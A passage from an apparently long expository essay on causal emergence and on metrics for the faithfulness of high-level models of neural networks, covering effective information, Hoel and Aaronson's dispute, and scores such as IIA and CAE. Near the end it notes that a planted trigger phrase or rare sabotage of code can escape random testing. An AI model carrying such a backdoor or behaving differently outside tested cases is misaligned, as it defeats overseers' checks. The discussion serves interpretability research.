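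Krakauer and colleagues also give a reason effective descriptions might be harder to find in trained networks than in physics. A fluid consists of huge numbers of nearly identical molecules that follow the same laws, while training uses the data to adjust every part of a network individually. In the extreme case, a network could match the regularities in its data one by one and never form a coarse-grained model of them. They quote Anthropic researchers who found that faithful descriptions of a model's mechanisms apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". This is a good reason to doubt that a whole language model has a compact effective theory, but a weaker reason to doubt that particular behaviours do, since a network could compute some things in an orderly way and memorise the rest.

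*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports a more direct test, on transformers trained on sequences from a process with a known set of hidden states. An algorithm sorted the transformers' activations into as many groups as there were hidden states. The test measured whether the groups predicted how new sequences would unfold, and whether forcing a transformer into a particular group had the expected effect. Groups from trained transformers predicted the transitions better than groups from untrained ones in every repetition. But when the sequences revealed little about the hidden states, the groups predicted no better than randomly assigned states, and forcing a transformer into a group no longer produced the matching behaviour. The coarse description of the transformer failed in this case even though the process still had discrete states.

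The algorithm in these experiments was given the number of states to look for, and the researchers could check its groups against the true ones. Nobody has a list of true states for ordinary language, so applying the test to a large language model would require an independent proposal for what the high-level variable is.

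## Can a coarse description carry more causal information than the full one?

A closed description predicts its own future as well as the full detail does. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the bolder claim that a coarse-grained description can score higher than the full one on a measure of causation. They called this causal emergence. If they are right, a small causal model of a large network could be a better causal account than the unit-by-unit model, and researchers could choose the right level of description by finding the highest score.

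### Effective information

The claim rests on a measure called effective information (EI). Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines EI as the mutual information between the state an experimenter sets a system to and the state that follows, when the experimenter sets every possible starting state equally often. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A light switch that always works has an EI of 1 bit, because its position determines whether the bulb is on or off. If the bulb stays dark 20% of the time when the switch is up, the EI falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 settings, each producing a different brightness, has an EI of 8 bits.

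For a system with n states, let P(e | c) be the probability that state e follows when someone sets state c, and let P(e) be the average of P(e | c) over all n starting states. Then

EI = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_e P(e | c) log₂ [P(e | c) / P(e)].

The highest possible score is log₂ n bits. A system can fall short of it because one starting state leads to several next states, or because several starting states lead to the same next state. Hoel measures these two shortfalls with determinism and degeneracy:

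determinism = 1 − H(E | C) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

Here H(E | C) is the average uncertainty about the next state, in bits, for someone who knows the starting state, and H(E) is the uncertainty for someone who doesn't. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

In the four-state chain from the previous section, without the leak, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead with equal probability to any of those three, and state 4 never changes. If all four starting states are equally likely, all four next states are too, so H(E) is 2 bits and degeneracy is 0. Starting in state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and starting in state 4 leaves none, so H(E | C) is 3/4 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits. Determinism is therefore 0.406, and EI is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

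Grouping states 1 to 3 as A and treating state 4 as B makes every transition certain. If someone sets the system to A half the time and to B the other half, the EI is 1 bit, 0.189 bits more than for the full description.

The gap can be much wider. In a system with 1,000 states, where 999 lead at random to one another and the last always leads back to itself, the full description scores about 0.011 bits and the two-group description still scores 1 bit.

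Grouping states can raise EI even in a system without noise, which matters for neural networks because their layers compute without randomness. Hoel describes a system of six logic gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Its determinism is 1, but many states lead to the same next state, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its EI is 2.43 bits. The best grouping removes the degeneracy and raises EI to 3 bits. The full description reaches the maximum EI only when every state leads with certainty to a different next state, and then no grouping can have a higher EI.

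### Codes for a noisy channel

Hoel explains the gain by comparing a causal system to a communication channel. A channel turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, and how much information it carries depends on how often the sender uses each input. Claude Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the most information it can carry under any choice of input frequencies. A good code gets close to that capacity by avoiding inputs that the receiver would confuse.

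The four-state chain works as a channel if the sender sets the current state and the receiver reads the next one. If each state stands for two binary digits, sending 12 digits takes six steps, but the receiver can't tell whether state 1, 2 or 3 was set and will probably make several errors. Using A for 0 and B for 1 takes 12 steps and produces no errors. Hoel argues that a coarse description is a code of this kind. Setting groups instead of exact states uses causal capacity that goes unused when every state is set equally often.

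The analogy explains where the extra information comes from, but it also suggests a difficulty, because a code lets the sender use more of a channel's capacity without increasing that capacity.

### Two different experiments

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2017 that the comparison uses a different experiment for each description, and he called the result a "normalization trick". In his eight-state example, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The full description scores 0.54 bits, and grouping the first seven states raises the score to 1 bit. But the full calculation sets the eight states equally often, which puts the system in the large group seven times out of eight, while the grouped calculation puts it there half the time.

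The same check is easy to make on the four-state chain. Setting its four states equally often sets A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. With those inherited probabilities, the uncertainty about the next group is

3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 0.811 bits,

and knowing the current group removes all of it. The grouped description therefore scores 0.811 bits, exactly the same as the full one. We can also run the comparison the other way, by choosing the detailed states so that each group comes up half the time.

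| How often each state is set | Full description | Grouped description |
|---|---|---|
| States 1 to 4: 1/4 each, so A 3/4 and B 1/4 | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| States 1 to 3: 1/6 each, state 4: 1/2, so A 1/2 and B 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In this chain, the coarse and full descriptions carry the same amount of causal information under the same interventions, so the whole gain of 0.189 bits comes from changing the interventions. In other chains, the full description can carry more under the same interventions, but the coarse one never can. Anyone who knows the exact state can work out its group, so the exact state is at least as useful for prediction.

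Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence*, a post in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that under Aaronson's rule, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require counting the microscopic states that make up "up" and "down", because those counts would determine how often to set each position. Experimenters instead flip the switch up half the time and down half the time, as in a randomised trial. Hoel also points out that some coarse descriptions leave out a component. Using the same interventions for both descriptions would then mean leaving that component out of the full description too, making it incomplete.

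Hoel is right that people can study switches without counting atoms, and 1 bit is a correct answer to a question about A and B. But Aaronson objects to comparing the 1 bit with the 0.811 bits. The two figures come from experiments with different interventions, so they can't show that the groups carry causal information that the exact states lack. Aaronson read a longer reply from Hoel and kept his position. Researchers studying neural networks can resolve the dispute in practice, because they choose the interventions and can apply the same ones when they compare a high-level model with the network.

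### Interventions on a group of unlike states

A coarse-grained intervention also has to specify what happens inside the group. In Hoel's definition, setting a group means setting each of its members equally often and averaging the results. This is harmless for A in the four-state chain because its three states all behave alike, but Hoel also allows groups whose states behave differently.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the resulting interventions can be ambiguous, as with total cholesterol. The average gives a definite number, but carrying out the same intervention another way would give a different one. A reviewer of the paper explains that this is worse than ordinary averaging over different patients because causal models assume that a cause has the same influence however someone sets it. If the method of setting a variable helps to predict the effect, the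 variable omits a distinction relevant to that effect.

Eberhardt and Lee's second objection is that grouping the states and then following the system for several steps may not give the same result as following the detailed system and then grouping. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 are grouped as A, and state 4 is B. States 1, 2 and 4 never change, while state 3 moves to state 4 with probability 0.3 at each step and otherwise stays put. Averaged over states 1, 2 and 3, the chance of moving from A to B in one step is 0.1, so the grouped model gives a chance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of reaching B within two steps. In the detailed system, only state 3 can reach B, with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 within two steps, so the average over the three states is 0.17. The disagreement grows with time, because the grouped model predicts that the system will almost certainly end up in B, but a system that starts in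 state 1 or 2 never gets there.

*Causal Emergence* attributes both problems to Hoel's averaging and to the uniform distribution of interventions, which comes from outside the system under study. A different reviewer defended the uniform distribution as reasonable for studying what a mechanism could do, but not for studying what a system actually does. Interpretability researchers usually want to know both, because they need to know how a network responds to interventions and care most about the activations that real prompts produce.

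### Causes or explanations?

Even if a grouped description's higher score is justified, it may mean only that the description supports causal explanation better, not that it has more causal power, as Dewhurst (2020) argues in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*. Hoel relies on the interventionist account of causation, which doesn't imply that one level contains powers missing from another. Setting a group also requires setting some detailed state, so every high-level intervention is also a low-level one. Dewhurst argues that if grouping the states created new causal power, something at the lower level would have to change too, but grouping changes only the description.

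He thinks the result still has some value. He compares causally emergent descriptions to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, which are regularities that can be described much more efficiently than by listing every detail. Such a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, even though someone with enough computing power could make the same predictions from the details.

Dewhurst's conclusion would disappoint anyone who hoped that EI would refute Kim's exclusion argument. It matters less for high-level models of neural networks, which only have to predict the effects of interventions correctly. Ambiguous groups are a more serious problem for these models because the ambiguity affects their predictions.

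### A dozen measures of causation

*Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) compares EI with about a dozen other measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, to test whether EI is unusual in favouring coarse descriptions. Ellery Eells's measure, for example, is the probability of the effect when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent.

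They calculated the measures for a system of 16 states in two groups of eight. The system always jumps from one group to the other, and they varied how predictably it landed on a particular state. They also chose interventions in three ways: setting every state equally often, setting states as often as the system visits them, and setting only states similar to the current one. Every measure gave the grouped description a higher score than the detailed one in at least some cases, mostly when the detailed transitions were noisy or overlapped.

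The exception, which Aaronson's objection predicts, is that the overall EI showed no causal emergence when the interventions followed the system's own behaviour. Comolatti and Hoel conclude that EI is a conservative measure, and note that some individual transitions still showed a gain.

Their survey makes it unlikely that causal emergence is a quirk of one formula, but the dozen results are not a dozen independent confirmations. Comolatti and Hoel themselves show that nearly all the measures combine the same two ingredients:

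- sufficiency, the probability P(e | c) that the effect follows the cause; and
- necessity, which is 1 minus the probability that the effect happens without the cause.

Determinism and degeneracy generalise these two ideas. Comolatti and Hoel also chose a system whose grouped description is perfectly predictable at every noise level, so noise could lower only the scores of the detailed description.

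They acknowledge that setting every state equally often can give remote possibilities too much weight. Suppose your friend promises to water your plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. If we give that possibility the same weight as your friend watering it, your friend's failure no longer looks like much of a cause. Neural networks have many equally remote possibilities. For example, no input can set the two first-pair units of the equality network to (5, 5).

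### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel acknowledges in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Now published* that the original theory did not convince everyone, partly because of EI. His 2025 revision, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces it with a score built directly from what he calls causal primitives. One version of the score is

CP = determinism + (1 − degeneracy) − 1 = determinism − degeneracy,

which is EI divided by log₂ n. The other version adds average sufficiency to average necessity and subtracts 1. Both give 1 to a system in which every state has its own certain effect.

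The revised theory also evaluates a series of levels instead of selecting a single best one. It starts with the full description, merges states step by step to produce coarser ones, and credits each level with the amount by which it raises the score. Hoel compares each description to a flat slice through a solid object, and thinks no single description captures everything the system does.

Hoel says that the new theory no longer depends on choosing a uniform distribution, and that it finds causal emergence even when the coarse description inherits its probabilities from the detailed one. The four-state chain bears him out, at least on the numbers:

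| Groups | Information, groups set equally often | CP | Information, inherited probabilities | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.811 bits | 0.41 | 0.811 bits | 0.41 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.918 bits | 0.58 | 0.811 bits | 0.51 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0.811 bits | 0.81 |

With inherited probabilities, CP doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, although the information is 0.811 bits in every row. CP rises only because we divide that amount by the logarithm of the number of states, which falls from log₂ 4 = 2 in the first row to log₂ 3 = 1.585 in the second and log₂ 2 = 1 in the third.

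The same explanation applies to Hoel's own example of causal emergence that the old theory missed. The system has eight states in two groups of four, and each state leads at random to a member of its own group. EI is 1 bit before and after grouping, so the old theory finds no causal emergence. CP rises from 1/3 to 1 because 1 bit is a third of the maximum for eight states and all of the maximum for two. CP is a reasonable measure of efficiency. Its rise shows that the grouped description makes no useless distinctions, not that it contains more information about what will happen.

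The version based on sufficiency and necessity involves no such division, and it still rises from 1/3 to 1 on the four-state chain under either distribution. Part of this rise occurs because the next group is easier to predict than the next exact state. State 1 leads to state 2 only a third of the time, but always to group A. If we keep the four exact states as causes and predict only the next group, the score is already 1/2.

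The rest of the rise, from 1/2 to 1, comes from grouping the causes. State 1 is sufficient for the chain to be in A next, but it isn't necessary, because states 2 and 3 are also sufficient. Being in A is both sufficient and necessary. The rise quantifies Yablo's point about the pigeon. In that sense the gain is real, and like proportionality, it gives a reason for choosing one true causal claim over another.

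### Searching all the levels

A single path leaves out most of the possible descriptions. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extended the theory to all of them by calculating CP for every way of dividing a system's states into groups. They credit each description with its gain in CP over the best of the finer descriptions beneath it. The descriptions that add something form what they call the emergent hierarchy.

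How the states are grouped matters much more than the number of groups. In one six-state system, the full description had a CP of 0.63, while two coarse descriptions with the same number of groups scored 0.13 and 0.84. In a five-state system, only five of the 52 possible descriptions raised the score. The description with the largest gain separated the starting state, the two states the system cycles between, and the two states where it can end.

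Jansma and Hoel then designed systems in which only one chosen level contributes. They built these systems from rings of states, where the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2. Merging all the states in a ring raises the score because it gives a single state that the system never leaves, but merging only some of them does not. Some of these systems have 877 possible descriptions, and exactly one of them raises the score.

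These results show that CP can recover an organisation built into a small system. But the number of possible groupings grows quickly, and eight states already allow 4,140. For larger systems, Jansma and Hoel used an algorithm that repeatedly merges states and explores only some of the possible paths. They applied it to randomly grown networks of 40 states. As new states became more likely to attach to well-connected ones, the contributions shifted from detailed descriptions to coarse ones.

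### From 40 states to a language model

Six on/off units can produce more than forty states. A layer of 4,096 such units has 2^4,096, or about 10^1,233, possible states, and a table of transition probabilities between two such layers would need about 10^2,466 entries. That is too many to write down, let alone to test every way of grouping the table's rows.

Real activations are numbers rather than on/off values, so the EI of the full description depends on how finely we round them. Suppose that a unit copies a value between 0 and 1 from the layer before. The EI is 8 bits if we round the value to 256 levels and 16 bits if we round it to 65,536. The size of any gain over the full description therefore also depends on the rounding.

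Researchers have applied these measures to neural networks in a limited way. Hoel cites 2020 work he did with Scythia Marrow and Eric Michaud, which found that EI changes as artificial networks learn. EI might therefore be useful for tracking training, but a change in EI doesn't identify which high-level variables a network has acquired. In 2025 Hoel suggested using the revised theory to study the levels of organisation in deep networks, and named interpretability and AI safety as possible applications.

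Other researchers use neural networks to find coarse descriptions of other systems, instead of studying the networks themselves. Yuan and colleagues describe the Neural Information Squeezer, a network that learns a coarse-graining from a system's data. Its successor, NIS+, learns the coarse description with the highest EI, and its developers tested it on simulated data and brain recordings. Learning a coarse-graining avoids a search through every possible grouping, but the result is still selected for having the highest EI, so the doubts about EI still apply.

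Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, avoid the table of states altogether by measuring something different. Their starting point is a quantity called Ψ (psi), which compares a high-level variable V with each low-level part X_j separately:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ_j I(X_j now; V later),

where I stands for mutual information. If Ψ is positive, V predicts its own future better than its parts do when we add up their separate contributions. Calculating it takes one comparison per part, so 4,096 units need only 4,096 comparisons.

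Ψ can be too low because parts often carry the same information, and the formula subtracts it once for each part that carries it. Suppose V predicts its own future with 1 bit of information, and each of 4,096 units carries the same half a bit about that future. The formula gives 1 − 2,048 = −2,047, which hides any contribution from the whole. Sas and colleagues add the repeated information back. In this example, the first correction adds 4,095 × 0.5 = 2,047.5, and the result is 0.5. Further corrections account for information that only some of the parts share, but the computation required grows quickly with each one.

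They tested the method on ten simulated birds and ten real fish, using the centre of the group as the high-level variable. When the simulated birds did not avoid one another and circled in a tight flock, the first correction raised the average Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. For the fish, it rose from about zero to 0.98.

The corrected measure could in principle handle thousands of units, but it would not settle whether a high-level model of a language model is faithful. Researchers have to supply the high-level variable in advance. The measure also relies on observing the system's normal behaviour without intervening on it, and Sas and colleagues warn that information measures capture statistical dependence rather than causal mechanisms. A variable that the network represents but never uses could still score well if it helped to predict its later value. Even a perfect score would only show how V compares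 with its parts taken one at a time, while a causal abstraction has to match what the network does as a whole.

### High scores for the wrong model

The leaky version of the four-state chain shows that a high EI isn't better evidence of a faithful model, even though EI requires interventions. In that chain, the grouping {1, 2}, {3}, {4} is exact, but {1, 2, 3}, {4} is not, because state 3 sometimes leads to state 4 and states 1 and 2 never do.

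| Groups | Exact? | EI, groups set equally often | Information, inherited probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | Yes | 0.689 bits | 0.689 bits |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | Yes | 0.693 bits | 0.689 bits |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | No | 0.758 bits | 0.558 bits |

The inexact grouping has the highest EI of the three. Dividing by log₂ n widens its lead, giving it a CP of 0.76, compared with 0.44 for the exact grouping and 0.34 for the full description. EI is calculated from the averaged probability that A leads to B, 0.1, and measures how informative the resulting two-state model is. It does not penalize the difference between that average and the actual behavior of states 1, 2 and 3.

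Inherited probabilities show the loss in this chain, but they aren't a general test of faithfulness either. If a system has eight states and always stays in its current one, putting the states into two groups of four gives an exact model, yet the information falls from 3 bits to 1. The two missing bits only specify which state within a group the system is in, which the grouped model isn't meant to predict.

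An exact high-level model may also have barely more EI than the full description. In the thirteen-unit equality network, the first hidden layer can take nine different patterns when the inputs are 0s and 1s. Five of them lead to the answer true and four to false. If we set the nine patterns equally often, the layer's EI about the answer is 0.991 bits. The exact high-level model's two "same or different" variables have four combinations, two for each answer, and an EI of 1 bit, which is just 0.009 bits higher. A single variable that means "any pattern that leads to true" also has an EI of 1 bit, although it leaves out how the network compares the pairs.

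A high EI shows that the states of a proposed model have reliable and distinct effects on average, given a particular way of setting them. Researchers could use it to choose among models that have already passed a separate test of accuracy. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel runs such a test by starting the detailed system in every possible state, following it for five steps, and discarding any coarse description whose predictions differ from what happens. The inexact grouping of the leaky chain would fail at the first step.

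Jansma and Hoel dropped this requirement in *Engineering Emergence*. They report that checking it did not change their results significantly, but they don't show the data. Their report may be enough to support a claim about how contributions spread across thousands of descriptions. But anyone relying on one particular description of a network needs to do the check, and a language model has far too many states to start it in each one, as the check requires.

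## How should the faithfulness of an approximate model be measured?

Researchers have to judge a high-level model of a large network from a sample of interventions, and they usually summarise the results as a single score. The score depends on which interventions they choose, how they compare the network with the high-level model, and how they combine the comparisons.

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern point out that almost every scientific model is approximate. Their main example is El Niño, a climate pattern in which part of the Pacific becomes unusually warm. The low-level model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many places along the equator. In 2016 Chalupka and colleagues learned a high-level model of the same system, with one variable for the winds and one for the temperatures. One value of the temperature variable matched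 what climate scientists call El Niño. The model's predictions were informative, but they only approximated the detailed system's behavior.

### Worst-case and average error

An exact high-level model gives the same result whether we intervene on the network and then summarise, or summarise and then intervene. If the two results differ, we can measure how far apart they are. For an intervention i,

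error(i) = d(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))),

where d is a distance between two high-level states. Beckers and colleagues judge a high-level model by its largest error over all the interventions it covers. Other definitions, such as the one in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, use the average error over interventions drawn from a stated probability distribution.

Suppose a low-level model adds two whole numbers, and a high-level model rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 12 + 25, the high-level model computes 10 + 20 = 30, which is right because the true sum, 37, also rounds down to 30. For 17 + 25, it gives 30 again, but the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs produce a carry, and each carry makes the high-level answer 10 too low. The worst-case error is 10, the average error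 is 4.5, and the high-level model is right 55% of the time.

An average can hide a failure that is rare but systematic. The thirteen-unit equality network gives the wrong answer, and so departs from the "same or different" model, whenever both pairs differ and the gap in one pair is more than 199 times the gap in the other. Suppose we test it on inputs where each gap is a random number between 0 and 1. One gap is more than 199 times the other in 1 of every 199 cases, so the network agrees with the high-level model 99.5% of the time. Interchange interventions give the same figure, because copying the first-pair units from another input only replaces one random gap with another.

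The worst-case error detects this failure but shows little about how common it is. When the answer can only be true or false, a single mismatch gives the largest possible error, so a model that fails once in a billion cases scores the same as one that always fails. Researchers can learn more by scoring different kinds of input separately, as Li and colleagues did for the formula "(a and b) or c", but this helps only if they have identified the right kinds to separate.

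### What the main scores test

The most common score for high-level models of neural networks is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. An intervention can set one variable or several, each to the value it takes on its own source input.

A high IIA may be weak evidence of faithfulness if the high-level model predicts that most interchanges won't change the answer. Suppose a binary variable has the same value in 95% of prompts. Two random prompts then share a value in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, and the high-level model predicts no change in any of them. If the network answers the original prompts correctly, copying a unit that has no effect on the answer would still give an IIA of at least 90.5%. Researchers can account for this by choosing more pairs of prompts with different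 values, or by reporting the IIA of an irrelevant unit for comparison.

IIA also checks only the output. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that doubles a number and then adds 3. A faulty high-level model triples the number, takes two-thirds of the result and adds 3. From the input 5, the system computes 10 and then 13, while the faulty model computes 15 and then 13. Their outputs always match, even after an interchange, because the system and the model each copy the middle value from their own run on the source input. Setting both middle values to 12 reveals the difference, since the system then gives 15 and the faulty model gives 11.

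Whether this is a real error depends on the alignment map. If the map can multiply the system's middle value by 1.5, the "faulty" model is the correct one in different units. Under IIA, the inputs determine what each middle value means, so the model passes, but a researcher who had specified the units beforehand would reject it.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether the distinctions that a high-level model ignores matter to the network's performance. It replaces the activations of each group of units that stands for a variable with activations from a random input on which the variable has the same value. Parts of the network that the high-level model treats as irrelevant get activations from any random input. If the high-level model is faithful, the network should perform about as well as before. The score is the share of the network's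 original performance that remains, on a scale where 0 is its performance with everything randomised.

In effect, causal scrubbing tests Woodward's conditional irrelevance on a sample of inputs, but it can't detect needless detail. A high-level model that assigned a different value to every input would pass automatically, because each input could only replace itself.

Many interpretability researchers propose a circuit instead of a complete high-level model. A circuit is a set of the network's own components that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers can test it by ablation, which means replacing the activations of all the other components with zeros, averages or values from a different prompt. A related test runs the network on an altered prompt and restores only the circuit's activations from the original one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, scores the second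 kind of test as

recovery = (g_restored − g_altered) / (g_original − g_altered),

where g measures the behaviour. In a sentence where John gives Mary a drink, for instance, g could be the network's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the final word. If g is 4 on the original prompt, −1 on the altered prompt and 3 after restoring the circuit, recovery is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

The score measures how much of the behaviour the circuit can restore, but not what its components compute. A circuit that includes the whole network always scores 1. Asiaee also counts any result above 1 as 1, so if the original value were 4, a restored value of 7 would get a perfect score.

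Méloux and colleagues propose a score that tests more of the high-level model, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). Each test has four steps:

1. Choose some high-level variables at random and give them random values.
2. Choose a random low-level state that realises those values.
3. In some of the tests, also disturb the unmapped variables with random noise.
4. Run both models and measure the distance between their results, which can include intermediate variables as well as the output.

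The CAE is the average distance, so a perfect score is 0. The noise in the third step tests the assumption that variables left out of the high-level model have no influence, which researchers often leave unexamined. Under this assumption, the high-level prediction stays the same when noise is added, so the CAE rises if the network's result changes.

This step needs care because a high-level model can leave out a component that matters. The exact high-level model of the thirteen-unit equality network omits the second hidden layer, and if noise in that layer changed the output, the CAE would count the change as an error. Méloux and colleagues avoid this problem in their electronic circuits by labelling such parts "internal" and not disturbing them. Anyone testing a language model would have to decide which units are internal and which are supposed to be irrelevant, and the score could depend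 on that decision.

### A benchmark with known answers

To compare metrics, Méloux and colleagues assembled ten systems that already have accepted high-level models. One is a neural network, a small transformer that Tracr compiled from a program for ranking three numbers. Another is the MOS 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, which the benchmark describes at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions. The others are:

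- a simulated gas of 128 particles, with the ideal gas law or a refinement of it as the high-level model;
- a simulation of individual predators and prey, with standard equations for the two populations;
- a network of genes in fly embryos, with a rule that connects two variables;
- two simulations of spreading heat;
- a simulated magnet; and
- two small electronic circuits that add binary numbers.

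Méloux and colleagues built the alignment map for each system by hand and then created faulty versions. In one circuit, for example, they replaced an "exclusive or" gate in the high-level model with an "or" gate. In the 6502, they fixed one bit of the accumulator at 0. A good metric should give low errors for the correct models and high errors for the faulty ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, they set the limits at 0.10 or less for a correct model and 0.15 or more for a faulty one.

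They tested more than thirty metrics in four families:

- **Observational metrics** compare outputs on ordinary inputs. They can't separate two mechanisms that produce the same outputs, and several apply only to systems that change over time.
- **Functional metrics** compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Some gave high errors even to correct models, although Méloux and colleagues warn that they computed one of these, the Sobol index, from too few samples on several systems.
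- **Information-theoretic and representational metrics** test what information a system's states contain. Two that reward compressing the input while keeping relevant information also gave high errors to correct models.
- **Causal metrics** compare the results of interventions. Those based on causal abstraction were the best at separating correct models from faulty ones and worked on the widest range of systems, but other causal metrics often failed to produce a score at all.

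The benchmark also includes six controlled failures, which Méloux and colleagues designed to be hard to notice. In each, the faulty model either matches the system's ordinary behaviour or fails only under particular interventions. No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric detected them consistently. The three causal scores below gave different results.

| Failure | What is wrong | IIA | CAE without noise in unmapped variables | Full CAE |
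|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | An omitted food supply affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Backup path | Two omitted variables can switch the output on | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong middle step | The model triples a number that the system doubles, then compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| False link | The model has a middle variable affect the output, but in the system it has no effect | Detected | Detected | Detected |
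| Unreachable value | The model has the wrong rule for a value that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Missing link | In the system a middle variable affects the output, but the model leaves this out | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The backup path shows most clearly why unmapped variables matter. The output is on if a middle variable m is on or if exactly one of two omitted variables, a and b, is on. In ordinary runs a and b never differ, so the output always equals m and the simple high-level model looks perfect. Noise makes a and b differ, which exposes the backup path. A language model could have a similar path that is active only in unusual conditions, and a test limited to the mapped variables would not find it.

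Méloux and colleagues report that IIA detected an error about a value that no input produces but missed the missing link. Both results are surprising. Standard interchange interventions copy only values that some input produces, so they should miss the first error. They should detect the second, because copying the middle variable changes the system's output but not the high-level model's. Their version of IIA may choose or score interventions differently, so these two results are weak evidence about IIA as interpretability researchers normally use it. IIA also missed the hidden influence and the backup path, as expected from its definition.

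For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough for the CAE to separate correct models from faulty ones. The gas needed more interventions because its measurements varied more from run to run. But Méloux and colleagues could compare each faulty model with a correct one. A researcher with a new high-level model of a language model has no correct version to compare it with, so they would have to decide whether a score of, say, 0.12 is good enough.

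The evidence that testing unmapped variables helps also comes mainly from the controlled failures. At most two of the ten main systems have any unmapped variables to disturb, so for the rest the two versions of the CAE are effectively the same test. All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, and the systems are far smaller and better understood than a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might have chosen different systems and faults. They also warn that a sufficiently complicated alignment map could still make a poor explanation pass, because the CAE evaluates whatever map it is given.

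Researchers could simplify a large network in stages and still limit the final error. Suppose one high-level model summarises the network and a second, simpler model summarises the first. If the tests at the different levels use compatible interventions, and researchers measure error as a standard distance between probability distributions, the total error is at most the sum of the two separate errors. But the errors can add up over many stages. Ten stages with an error of 0.02 each guarantee only that the total is at most 0.2.

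### How many tests does a rare error take?

Thirty tests are enough only for common errors. If a high-level model is wrong on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Share of cases where the model is wrong | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one error | Errors in 100 million cases |
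|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 100 |

The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula. Méloux and colleagues checked this with compiled transformers that rank between 2 and 15 numbers. Their faulty high-level model gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the smallest, which happens once in ℓ cases for a list of length ℓ. The number of tests needed to detect the fault grew in proportion to ℓ, as the formula predicts, even though the transformers also became larger. A larger network does require more computation per test, because each test runs the network.

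Researchers checking ordinary behaviour need only a few hundred tests to find out whether a high-level model is right at least 99% of the time, even for a network with billions of parameters. But improving a model makes its remaining errors harder to find. Changing the weight in the equality network from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces failures from 1 case in 199 to 1 in 1,999, and raises the number of tests needed from about 600 to about 6,000.

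Random testing is much less reassuring about rare dangerous behaviour. If 30,000 random tests reveal no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A widely used language model could meet that bound and still depart from its high-level model thousands of times a day. An average error rate also gives every error the same weight, whether the network chooses an unexpected synonym or sabotages a piece of code.

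A hidden trigger can be too rare for random sampling to detect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular five-token phrase would appear at a given position in random text about once in 3 × 10²³ cases. Real text isn't random, but someone who plants a trigger can choose a phrase that ordinary users never type. We would then learn almost nothing from random prompts about what the network does when the phrase appears.

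Researchers can improve their chances of finding failures by testing suspicious cases more often, and Asiaee describes how to do this without distorting the average error. Suppose they draw 70% of tests from the usual distribution and 30% from a method that looks for failures. They weight each result by the test case's probability under the usual distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. Cases that the search makes more common count for less, so the weighted average still estimates the usual error rate.

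If the normal error rate is 1 in 10,000 and the search raises it to 1 in 100, the mixture has an error rate of about 0.3%. Having a 95% chance of finding an error then takes fewer than 1,000 tests instead of 30,000. The gain depends on having a good idea of where to look. In Asiaee's experiments, searching for failures worked better for finding errors but was slower to confirm that an accurate model was accurate.

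Interventions inside the network can also make a rare failure common. The backup path in the benchmark never affects the output in ordinary runs. If researchers set a and b at random, the two values differ half the time, and the output is then wrong whenever m is off. With m off half the time, one test in four reveals the error. So p depends on the chosen tests as well as the network, and disturbing internal parts might reveal a hidden mechanism even if researchers could never guess the prompt that activates it. They would still have to disturb the right parts in the right way, and a language model has far more combinations to try than the benchmark.

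### Guarantees for an average score

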